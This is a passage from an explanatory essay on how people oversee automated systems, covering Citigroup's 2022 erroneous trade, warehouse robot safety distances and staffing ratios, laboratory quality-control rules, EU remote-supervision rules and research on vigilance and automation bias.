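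The trader's choice of algorithm also limited the sales, although the algorithm was not a safety control. It was a VWAP algorithm, which spread the selling over the rest of the day, so most of the $189 billion was still unsold when the trader found the error. An algorithm designed to trade at once could have sold much more by then.

People had several chances to intervene. Within six seconds of the orders arriving, the software generated 284 information alerts, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The desk that normally watched for such alerts had handed over its duties at 08:48, because of planned leave, to a desk that usually looked after orders from outside clients. The covering staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, and they answered clients' questions about the fall. They didn't escalate the alerts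 or connect the fall with their own bank.

A separate risk team had the opposite problem, because its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, then followed up four hours later when nobody had answered.

By then the trader had already found the mistake. At 09:07 they checked another risk system, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. It showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling began.

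Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and European shares temporarily lost €300 billion in value, according to Fortune (2022). Nasdaq Stockholm let the trades stand because its own systems had worked normally. A market-wide limit set at 8%, like South Korea's, would not have stopped this fall.

Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London 11 days later and cut the limit on each order to $250 million. The basket limit would have prevented this error, but it is still 69 times the size of the intended trade. If a trader typed one extra zero and created a $580 million basket, the soft blocks would have to catch it.

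### Keeping robots away from people

Warehouses can avoid many of these calibration problems by keeping people and robots apart. Amazon's storage robots work inside a fenced area. A technician who needs to pick up a dropped item asks for access, and the software clears or stops the robots in that part of the floor. If someone opens a gate without permission, a switch on the gate triggers a protective stop. The robots should restart only after someone has checked that the area is empty and deliberately reset the system from where they can see the area.

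Stopping a whole area for one dropped item also delays robots elsewhere, because the stopped robots block them. In 2019 Amazon described a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down and plan routes around the wearer. Before that, workers had to mark the cells where they would work. The vest is more convenient, but it protects only its wearer, and only while its battery and radio work. Robots that share space with people therefore need sensors that can detect anyone.

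The usual sensor is a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor at about ankle height and measures the distance to whatever it hits. Engineers set an outer zone in which the robot slows down and an inner zone in which it stops. For a fixed machine, such as a robot arm, the standard ISO 13855 has long used this formula for the minimum distance between the edge of the detection zone and the danger:

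S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, normally 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a person can reach before the sensor detects them. With a horizontal scanner at height H, C is 1,200 − 0.4H millimetres, but never less than 850.

If the scanner is 300 millimetres above the floor and the arm takes half a second to stop, K × T is 800 millimetres and C is 1,080, so the detection zone must begin at least 1.88 metres from the arm. Halving the stopping time would reduce this by only 40 centimetres, because most of the distance allows for a person's reach.

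A mobile robot is moving too, so its own travel counts. If it drives at speed v, reacts in time t and brakes at a rate a, it needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot travels 1.05 metres before stopping. This takes 1.2 seconds, during which a person walking towards it covers another 1.92 metres. They therefore need to start almost three metres apart, plus an allowance for reach and measurement error. If the robot moves at half the speed, the total falls to about 1.5 metres, so slowing down in the outer zone helps a lot, even before it is clear whether the person will come closer.

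Safety engineers normally keep the protective stop separate from the software that plans routes. Standards for driverless trucks call for a safety function with a less than one-in-a-million chance of dangerous failure per hour. Engineers can show this much more easily for a scanner and a brake circuit than for a learned model. A fleet of 1,000 robots running nonstop operates for 8.8 million hours a year, so even this standard would allow up to about nine such failures a year, though most would probably happen with nobody nearby.

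A scanner also has blind spots. Its beam covers a thin horizontal layer, so it can detect a person's ankles but miss an arm reaching in from above or the raised forks of a truck. It can also stop the robot for a piece of plastic wrapping. If that happens often, staff have an incentive to shrink the zones, which saves time but leaves the robot less distance to stop before it reaches a person.

### Checking the analyser with known samples

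No sensor can directly detect that an analyser is measuring potassium wrongly, so the laboratory checks it with a control, a sample whose potassium concentration is already known. The analyser processes the control as it would a patient's blood. US rules normally require at least two controls with different concentrations on each day of testing, and many laboratories run them more often.

Suppose a control usually measures 4.00 millimoles per litre with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the laboratory rejects any run in which the control is more than three standard deviations from 4.00, meaning below 3.82 or above 4.18, random variation will cause it to reject about three good runs in 1,000. A limit of two standard deviations would catch more faults, but if each run included two controls, the laboratory would also reject about 9% of good runs.

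In 1981 James Westgard and colleagues proposed combining several rules so that laboratories could detect more faults without so many false alarms. In the usual version, a control more than two standard deviations from its mean is only a warning to check the other rules:

| Rule | Reject the run if | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One control is more than 3 standard deviations from its mean | Random errors and large shifts |
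| 2-2s | Two controls in a row are more than 2 standard deviations away on the same side | Shifts |
| R-4s | In one run, one control is more than 2 standard deviations high and another more than 2 low | Random errors |
| 4-1s | Four in a row are more than 1 standard deviation away on the same side | Smaller shifts |
| 10x | Ten in a row are on the same side of the mean | Small, lasting shifts |

If a fault raises every potassium result by 0.12, or two standard deviations, the 1-3s rule detects it in 29% of runs with two controls. Adding the 2-2s rule within the same run raises the detection rate to 41%, while false rejections increase only from about 0.5% to 0.6%.

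That still leaves a 59% chance of missing the shift in any one run. For potassium this may be acceptable, since a difference of 0.12 will rarely change a patient's treatment. Laboratories can use stricter rules for tests where small errors matter more.

When a run fails, the middleware stops releasing results for that test. Staff then have to find the cause and decide which earlier results to repeat, because the fault could have started at any time since the last good control.

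### Watching the average patient

Patients' own results can reveal a fault between control runs. One patient's potassium may be high for many reasons, but the average of 50 patients should be fairly stable. If individual results have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the average is

0.4 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.057

A limit of three standard deviations would raise an alarm when the average moves by about 0.17. If a fault adds 0.3 to every result, the average will typically reach that limit after 28 or 29 patients. A laboratory that measures potassium 60 times an hour would detect the fault in about half an hour. The next control run would almost certainly detect it too, but that run might be hours away.

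Averaging over more patients detects smaller shifts but takes longer to detect large ones. With 100 patients, the limit shrinks to 0.12, but the same fault takes about 40 patients to reach that limit. Many laboratories also discard extreme results or give recent ones more weight.

The main weakness is that the mix of patients changes. If a kidney clinic sends 20 samples whose potassium averages 0.8 above normal, they raise the average of 50 samples by 0.32 and set off an alarm even though the analyser is working correctly.

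Learned versions are designed to remove such differences. A model predicts each result from information such as the patient's age, ward and diagnosis, and the software averages the gaps between predicted and actual results. If the model explains half of the variance in potassium, the limit for 50 patients falls from 0.17 to 0.12, and the alarm comes after about 20 patients instead of 28.

If the model's inputs include other results from the same analyser, a fault that affects them all may partly cancel out and be harder to detect. Frequent retraining could also train the model to treat a slow drift as normal. A fixed control sample with a known concentration doesn't have this problem, so laboratories use controls alongside patient averages.

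### Who sets the limits, and how they go stale

ESMA wants trading, risk management and compliance staff to set pre-trade controls together, with help from IT. Traders know what a normal order looks like, but they also lose out when a limit stops a good one. In a warehouse, the company that installs the robots usually calculates the safety zones, and the site's safety staff need to check them against how people actually move around. A laboratory's director is responsible for its quality-control rules, although technologists often do the calculations.

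The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined. Some firms, however, had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. If nobody is responsible for a limit, it can easily remain in place long after the reason for it has gone.

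One such limit at Citigroup suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change for the next two years, and on the morning of the $444 billion basket the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the error.

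Limits can also be too easy to change. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the same company made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit without the required approval, according to the PRA. Only 31 were increases, and the traders didn't know they needed approval.

In the other two fields, a limit can become unsuitable even though its number stays the same. If worn brakes slow the mobile robot at 1.0 metre per second squared instead of 1.5, it needs another 38 centimetres to stop, but the scanner's zone is no larger. A laboratory that copies a control's standard deviation from the manufacturer's leaflet may use 0.12 when its own analyser varies by only 0.06. Its limit of three standard deviations is then six of the analyser's own, and the shift of 0.12 would almost never push a result past it.

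One remedy is to count how often each limit acts. ESMA expects trading firms to collect these statistics and use them when they revise their controls. A limit may be too loose if it never acts, and people may learn to ignore it if it acts constantly. Publishing the counts is more controversial, and one respondent to ESMA's circuit-breaker proposals argued that it might lead exchanges to loosen their limits to avoid frequent halts.

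Counting wouldn't necessarily have revealed the fault behind Citigroup's 600 orders a second. Four months earlier, the business had asked engineers to switch off some checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the duplicate-order control and checks on volume and price. The bank's monitors received no alert because the duplicate-order control, which would normally have notified them, was off. The exchange noticed the problem, and by the time Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order, the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

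## What the person on duty does

Automatic limits handle events that are too fast for a person or simple enough for a threshold. The person on duty handles the rest, such as a trading program that is buying more than usual but still within its limits, or a robot that has stopped with nothing visibly wrong.

### On a trading desk

A person monitoring trading typically has a screen that shows each algorithm's position, its profit or loss, the orders it has sent and cancelled, and how much of each limit it has used. Alerts appear in a list beside these figures. If an algorithm has bought twice as many shares as usual by 10 a.m., the monitor checks whether a client has placed a large order or news has moved the market, then asks the trader in charge. Depending on the authority the firm has given her, the monitor may leave the algorithm alone, slow it down, pause it or cancel its orders.

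Article 16 of the European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading firms requires at least two people to monitor trading in real time: the trader in charge of the algorithm and a member of the risk staff. The risk staff can work for the firm or for an outside company, but they must be able to challenge the trader and can't report to them. Monitoring must continue whenever the firm is sending orders, including clients' orders that go out under the firm's trading code.

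The trader knows best what the program is supposed to do, but has little reason to investigate when it unexpectedly makes money. Risk staff don't share in the profit and can ask where it came from. But having a second group on watch doesn't help much if the people on duty look for the cause of a problem in the wrong place, as Citigroup's covering desk did in May 2022.

The five-second deadline described earlier applies only to the alert. The human response just has to be timely, and the firm must act as soon as possible after the alert, including by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary. Suppose a faulty program sends 50 orders a second. The alert appears after five seconds, the monitor takes 30 seconds to understand it, and she needs another minute to reach the trader and agree to pause the program. By then the program has sent 4,750 orders.

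The five seconds also begin only when the event occurs, and the firm largely decides what counts as an event. If the alert is set for a position of €5 million and a program overbuys by €50,000 a minute, the fault runs for 100 minutes before the five seconds begin. A firm could therefore comply with the rule and still learn of a slow fault very late. Some displays, like the one that showed Knight Capital's positions in 2012, don't raise alerts at all, so somebody has to be looking at the right number.

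The UK kept the five-second rule after leaving the EU, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets the same deadline for alerts from exchanges' own monitoring. Firms must make sure that exchanges and regulators can reach the monitoring staff at all times, because an exchange may notice a problem that the firm's own software misses. Firms must also test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

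### Knowing what normal looks like

To recognise unexpected trading, a monitor has to know what the program was expected to do. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that many kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms. The better inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour, its markets and the people approved to operate it, and some also listed its risk limits. Other firms left out who was approved to operate an algorithm, which would make it harder for a monitor to find that person quickly.

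Monitors watch new algorithms most closely. Firms in the review started with small pilot trades and examined them carefully before letting a program trade more. This is a good time to find a mistake, since the orders are small and the people who wrote the program are probably watching too. Six months later, the same monitor may be watching dozens of programs and remember little about this one.

Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, don't usually monitor trading live, but they are supposed to question how the algorithms behave. The rules require them to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The FCA found that weaker technical knowledge limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour at some of the ten firms. At others, compliance staff questioned developers closely before a launch. Some firms' annual self-assessments didn't cover compliance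 training, so those firms may not have known how much their compliance staff understood.

The FCA also found cases where a few people were responsible for a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, such as placing orders to mislead other traders. Staff investigate these alerts separately from the live monitoring for faults, so the finding doesn't show how busy the people doing the live monitoring were.

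The FCA published no alert counts, so the figures here are hypothetical. If a firm generates 300 market-abuse alerts a day and each takes five minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes 25 hours. Two analysts working eight hours each would have to spend only about three minutes on each alert or fall behind. Some firms had someone re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, which is a sensible way to check whether people are closing them too quickly.

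A learned component doesn't change the basic duty to watch. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, neither MiFID II nor the detailed rules specifically address AI. Linklaters adds that AI-based algorithmic trading isn't a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it. In practice, a learned model makes the monitor's job harder, because the program's expected behavior can change each time the firm retrains it.

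### On the warehouse floor

A floor technician's work often begins when a robot stops. The map shows where it is and perhaps an error code. The technician gets access to that part of the floor, walks in, and picks up the fallen item or resets the robot. The fix may take ten seconds, while the walk and the access procedure take several minutes.

Companies and researchers sometimes call people who look after robots "robot wranglers". *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 research papers that use the term. The work in those papers ranged from charging robots and resetting them between tasks to protecting bystanders. Eighteen papers described physical work with the robot, and only six described work without touching it.

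Ten of the papers described trained wranglers and four described untrained ones. The other 22 didn't include this information, probably because most mentioned the role only in passing. The review shows that researchers have written little about this job, though many robot fleets depend on it. It can't show how well warehouse technicians are trained, because it also covers robots in laboratories, museums and other places.

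Some people help warehouse robots remotely. When a robot arm can't find a good way to pick up a package, its software can send a camera image to a helper, who marks a spot or outlines the package so the arm can try again. The next image may come from a building in another city, and the helper doesn't need to know about the rest of the floor. Jiang and colleagues describe a broader arrangement at Amazon, where operators can intervene when a robot fails to complete an action, encounters uncertainty or reaches a safety-critical state.

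Control-room staff manage the flow of work rather than individual robots. Suppose a warehouse has to pick 12,000 items in the next four hours. Its ten open stations each handle 240 items an hour, so they will pick only 9,600. Meeting the target would take 12.5 stations, so the controller opens three more. She may have to move people from another part of the building to staff them, and the extra robots will add to congestion in the aisles. If the floor is already crowded, delaying some less urgent orders may work better.

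People who supervise mobile robots remotely often watch several camera feeds on one screen. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) explain in *Attune* that some watch continuously for long periods, while others respond only when the software raises an alert. Waiting for alerts lets one person cover more robots, but how many depends on how often the robots need help and how long the help takes.

### How many robots one person can look after

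Suppose a robot arm works alone for an average of 600 seconds, then needs 12 seconds of help choosing a grasp. It takes up 12 of every 612 seconds of the helper's time, or about 2%. One helper can therefore look after at most 51 such robots:

fan-out = (time alone + help time) ÷ help time = (600 + 12) ÷ 12 = 51

This formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, which defines the time alone as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It is obvious when an arm reaches that point, if the arm stops and waits. But a mobile robot may keep driving quickly into a dead end, and someone watching would want to intervene long before the robot detected a problem. The time alone also depends on trust, since a person who distrusts a robot will check on it sooner.

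The limit of 51 assumes that each robot needs help just as the helper finishes with another. Real requests come at random, so some robots have to wait. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which working times and help times vary randomly, both following exponential distributions.

| Robots per helper | Share of time the helper is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
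| 20 | 39% | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 58% | 14 seconds |
| 40 | 75% | 28 seconds |
| 51 | 91% | 63 seconds |

With 51 robots, the average robot waits more than a minute for 12 seconds of help. The helper still isn't busy all the time, because waiting robots don't make new requests. A minute's wait may be acceptable for an arm at its own station, but a mobile robot waiting in a narrow aisle also blocks the robots behind it. A company with such aisles would probably want no more than 20 or 30 robots per helper, even though the helper would look underemployed.

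Help also takes longer when one person has many robots. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the helper has to remember what each robot was doing, and people can keep only a few things in short-term memory. If the helper needs six seconds to understand each new scene before the 12-second correction, the upper limit falls from 51 robots to 34. Showing the helper the last few seconds of video or the robot's failed attempts might save some of that time.

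This kind of mental effort is hard to time directly, because nobody can tell whether a person looking at a screen is thinking about the robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore estimate it from the number of robots a person can keep active. If each robot needs attention once every 100 seconds and a person can keep ten going, each interaction must take about ten seconds of attention, even if the mouse clicks take only two.

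A large fan-out isn't always good. If a warehouse halves its mobile robots' speed, each robot may take twice as long to reach its next problem, and the formula then gives almost twice as many robots per person. But the warehouse gains nothing, because each robot also does half as much work.

The formula also treats robots as independent. If 20 robots queue behind one that has broken down, the monitor may receive 20 alerts for a single fault. Clearing the broken-down robot resolves them all, but she may lose time working out which one it is. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, finds the older fan-out models too optimistic, partly because their measure of the time a robot spends alone mixes the robot's ability with the person's behaviour. Its new model measures the two separately.

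### Ratios in practice

In research on robot teams, reported ratios range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. The robots that need several people include those steered directly through difficult places, such as collapsed buildings. Plus One Robotics, which sells remote help for warehouse robot arms, has advertised up to 50 robots per person. That is close to the limit in the example above, so it would require less frequent requests, shorter help or a tolerance for waiting.

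One person can look after far fewer machines when the work is physical. Amazon's stowing robot dropped an item in 3.8% of attempts, or roughly nine times an hour at its average pace. If picking up and checking each item takes a minute, one person could clear up after at most six or seven robots. Feeding items to the robots takes even more labour, with one worker needed for every three robots.

A company can quote very different staffing ratios for the same robots, depending on which workers it counts. One remote helper might serve 50 robot arms while 17 people feed them and eight clear up after them. The useful figure for a manager is the total hours of human work per thousand items, including the time floor technicians spend walking.

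### What a remote supervisor must be able to see

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also covers remote monitoring. It includes a section on the "supervisory function" of autonomous mobile machines, which include self-driving warehouse robots. The law applies from 20 January 2027, including in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

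The law defines this function as non-permanent remote surveillance, so nobody has to watch every robot continuously. But the system must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area. It must also alert the supervisor to current or imminent situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention.

A map with a dot for each robot might not be enough, because it doesn't show a fallen box or a person who has climbed over a fence. The law lets the supervisor see the area "directly or indirectly", so cameras should be acceptable. For a floor with hundreds of robots, a practical design might show the map most of the time and open the nearest camera's feed when a robot raises an alert.

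The supervisor may use the function only to stop a machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. The machine's control system must still perform its safety functions while carrying out these commands. For example, a supervisor who starts a robot can't override its safety scanner.

Under these limits, a supervisor can back a robot stuck behind a box into a safe spot, but steering it around the box and on to its destination seems to exceed the supervisory function. A manufacturer offering full remote steering would probably have to meet the law's separate requirements for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the machine stops receiving a valid signal. The limits don't apply to a fixed robot arm, so a remote helper can still choose its grasps.

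The law allows the supervisor to act only when they can see the area and the machine's protective devices are working. This makes sense for starting a robot. Read literally, the rule also covers stopping one, which a supervisor who has just lost the camera picture may have especially good reason to do. The law partly solves this problem by requiring that the machine can't operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A careful manufacturer could treat a lost picture as an inactive function and stop the robot automatically.

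These requirements apply to the design of new machines, so robots already on a warehouse floor won't need new screens in January. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will become part of the machinery law instead of applying through the AI Act. This matters for a learned model that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, but much less for one that only predicts traffic jams.

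### Working through held results

A technologist reviewing a held result usually sees the patient's earlier results, the analyser's flags and the rule that stopped the release. She can release the result, repeat the test, ask for a new sample or phone the ward. In the United States, she typically has a degree in laboratory science or a related subject and a professional certificate. She needs much longer training than a remote grasp helper because she has to know what could have gone wrong inside the analyser and how a doctor might use the result.

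At Mayo Clinic's pace of one result per second, a laboratory that released 90% automatically would hold six results a minute. If a technologist needed 20 seconds to review each one, this alone would keep two people fully occupied. If one result in five also needed three minutes at the bench, the laboratory would need between five and six people.

Those figures assume that work arrives evenly. If 60% of the day's results came during the seven busiest hours, the pace in those hours would double to about 12 held results a minute, and the laboratory would need twice as many technologists. It can reduce the peak a little by letting routine results wait, but an emergency department may need a potassium result within the hour. Raising the automatic release rate from 90% to 95% would halve the queue without extra staff, which is why laboratories give their release rules so much attention.

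Titus reports that Block, the Mayo laboratory's co-director, said checking results by hand had become so monotonous that it led to fatigue and potential errors. To reduce this work, Mayo prefers to hold results that a technologist can act on. If a tube is nearly empty, the technologist can pour the blood into a tube with a raised bottom, where the analyser's probe can reach it. If the sample's yellow colour doesn't match its protein level, an abnormal antibody may be interfering with the test, and the technologist can investigate.

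If a rule holds every slightly low sodium result, the technologist has nothing to do except look at each one and press "release". After a few hundred, she is likely to press the button more quickly. The rule has then added delay and work, and may have made her less careful with the next result.

Mayo's principle shouldn't rule out checks that rarely find anything. Suppose one held result in 200 turns out to be an error. If the technologist spends 20 seconds on each result, she reads for about 67 minutes to find it. That is a reasonable use of her time if the error could lead a doctor to treat a patient for a potassium level the patient doesn't have, but not if it would change a sodium level from 138 to 136. When deciding which rules to keep, the laboratory has to consider how bad a missed error would be as well as how many holds are useful.

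Technologists check the rules as well as the results. Mayo discovered the problem with its new analyser's haemolysis warning, mentioned earlier, because a technologist noticed that the software had released a result it should have held. The fault affected three tests.

Block described two ways to test such rules before they go live. In dry testing, staff run simulated results through the software, which lets them try almost every combination cheaply. In wet testing, they order a test for an imaginary patient and run a real sample through the whole system. Wet testing is slower and uses up expensive chemicals, but it also checks the messages the analyser actually sends. Block said it would have caught the haemolysis problem. Mayo had done too little wet testing during a period of staff turnover and pandemic work, and afterwards wrote a plan setting out which changes need which kind of test.

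### Software that helps the monitor

A monitor with 50 alerts can't investigate them all at once, so the order matters. One simple way to rank them is by the expected harm of waiting, divided by the time needed to check:

priority = probability that the problem is real × harm per minute if it is ÷ minutes to check

| Alert | Probability | Loss per minute if real | Time to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
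| Position larger than expected | 5% | €10,000 | 2 minutes | 250 |
| Exchange keeps rejecting orders | 90% | €100 | 1 minute | 90 |
| Data feed running late | 50% | €200 | 5 minutes | 20 |

The formula puts the large position first, although it is probably a false alarm. Sorting by probability alone would put the rejected orders first and the position last. However, the formula's ranking depends on a probability that is hard to estimate for rare events. If the position's true probability is 1% instead of 5%, its priority falls to 50 and the rejected orders should come first.

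Trading firms publish little about the software their live desks use to rank alerts. Even a crude ranking would have improved Citigroup's list of 711 warnings, which had the most useful one at the bottom. But the person on duty may learn to read only the top of a ranked list, in which case a badly ranked alert may be little better than no alert.

A summary can save the technologist from opening several screens. For the haemolysed potassium sample described earlier, a language model could write that the result has risen from 4.2 to 5.4, the haemolysis index is 350, and the other results are unchanged. The Claude-based system that researchers tested on Italian laboratory reports in 2025 did a similar job. A summary that also suggested requesting a new sample would save a few more seconds, but the technologist would then be checking a recommendation instead of forming her own opinion first.

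Robotics researchers have gone further and built software that tries to fix a problem before calling anyone. Jiang and colleagues note that most models that control robots predict the next movement but don't check whether the task has succeeded. They tested their own system on a real arm and in simulations of up to 64 robots. It can run a second model that checks for failures using the camera images and the record of what the robot has done. If the second model detects a failure, the system can retry or call for help, as described earlier.

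*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives an example in which a general-purpose AI model does the checking itself. A grasping program reports success, but the camera on the robot's wrist shows that the cup is still on the shelf. The model infers that the handle was hiding the best place to grip, so it moves the camera to another angle and tries a different grasp. A separate, faster monitor checks for people and collisions and can stop the robot without waiting for the model. This division is sensible because a delay is acceptable when the robot misses a cup, but not when a person is in its path.

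Zhou and colleagues' Attune addresses the monitor's attention instead of the robot's mistakes. Before a company deploys its robots, an operator watches two of them through six camera views while software tracks her eyes. She then replays moments when her gaze moved and explains what drew it, such as a gripper opening. A language model labels more of these moments and summarises her habits for her to confirm. Designers could use the summary to make a robot doing a routine task less distracting while another does something risky. Participants' gaze patterns varied, which supports adapting a system to the individual. However, they watched only two robots, and watching 50 would be much harder.

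When software solves the easy cases, the monitor gets fewer but harder ones. In the fan-out example, suppose the software fixes four out of five failed grasps without help. Each robot then calls a person about once every 3,000 seconds instead of every 600. If each call still took 12 seconds, one helper could theoretically look after 251 robots, but if the harder cases take 40 seconds each, the limit is 76. The helper also gets fewer simple grasps to practise on, so the company may need to train people with recorded cases before giving them the hard ones.

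## How reliably people notice a failure

When software handles the easy cases, the person on duty is left with the hard ones and gets little practice for them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of this problem. It describes industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes a designer who sees operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These are mostly rare and difficult, and the designer didn't choose them to suit people's abilities.

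Rare tasks still require skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who spends years watching a computer make these adjustments gradually returns to a beginner's level of skill. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.

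The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

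Better automation therefore makes the remaining human job harder. An operator who has to step in once a year, rather than once a day, gets almost no practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge also calls this "an impossible task", because the operator can't repeat the calculations in time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. That seems too strong, since checking a result is often easier than producing it. A trader can't work out the best size for each of 667 child orders, but can easily see that the program has bought twice as many shares as the client wanted.

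The argument about practice also fits some jobs better than others. The thyroid laboratory's software held about 22% of results, so technologists there get plenty of practice with unusual ones, but a risk analyst may go years without seeing a trading program run out of control.

### Why most alerts are false

Checking a case for faults has four possible outcomes. A hit is a fault that the person or program catches, and a miss is a fault that they don't. A false alarm is an alert about a case with no fault, and a correct rejection is a case with no fault that they don't flag.

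Suppose one case in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 90% of the faults but also raises an alert for 5% of the good cases. In 100,000 cases, the outcomes would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Good | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct rejections | 99,900 |

The share of alerts that are real is

hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 90 ÷ 5,085 ≈ 1.8%

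The monitor has to investigate about 56 alerts to find one fault, and she would be right 98% of the time if she dismissed every alert. A detector that caught every fault would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves a detector much more than catching a few more faults.

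One in 1,000 is a realistic rate for blood samples that carry the wrong patient's name. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives about that rate but says it is probably too low, because many errors go unreported. A podcast from the journal Clinical Chemistry mentions an estimate of one in 3,500. At that rate, only about 0.5% of the alerts in this example would be real.

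Nobody knows the true error rate, because laboratories can count only the errors they find. *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* compared the blood types of samples labelled with the same patient's name. The types differed in 3.17 cases per 1,000, but the laboratory had identified only 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000. Even this method can't detect a swap between two people with the same blood type.

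A laboratory can avoid most false alarms by following up only the most suspicious samples. In *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023), a model examined 38,187 blood counts that had already passed a hospital laboratory's routine checks. Each week for 22 weeks, staff tested the blood group and red-cell type of the five samples that the model ranked as most likely to be swapped. Of these 110 samples, 12 had been swapped, so 10.9% of the alerts were real. However, if one in 1,000 samples had been swapped, there would have been about 38 swaps, and most would have gone undetected.

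### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a pointer move around a plain clock face. The pointer normally moved in equal steps but occasionally made a double step, which the watcher had to report.

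Mackworth published the first results in 1948. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews. In later experiments, at least half of the total decline usually happened within the first 15 minutes.

Bainbridge cited this work to argue that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Detection does decline over time, but people don't suddenly stop noticing things. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reports results from three early laboratories. The share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the others. Even fresh watchers therefore missed many signals.

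Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals over time. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, more reluctant to report one, or more likely to look away or think about something else. False alarms often decline along with hits, which suggests reduced perception isn't the whole explanation. Reluctance may be reasonable, since a person who has seen few signals learns that they are rare.

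These experiments mostly used simple displays, and the results for complicated ones conflict. In one study, people watching three displays at once got worse almost immediately. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout. The half-hour figure is therefore a poor basis for setting shift lengths on a trading desk.

### When the machine is usually right

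People who monitor automated systems now usually have software that does much of the checking. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied what happens when such software makes mistakes. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for engine faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

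Participants caught about a third of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, where watching the engine was their only task, participants did well under both conditions. Someone who only has to monitor may therefore cope with reliable automation, but few employers pay for a person to do nothing else. Staff on Citigroup's covering desk, for example, had to answer clients as well as read alerts.

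Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The missed engine faults are errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of commission among 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with a model's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

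The 560 assessments include those in which the model was right, so the experts followed wrong advice more than 7% of the times they received it. But people's estimates vary from day to day, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway. The experts were more accurate overall with the model than without it. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

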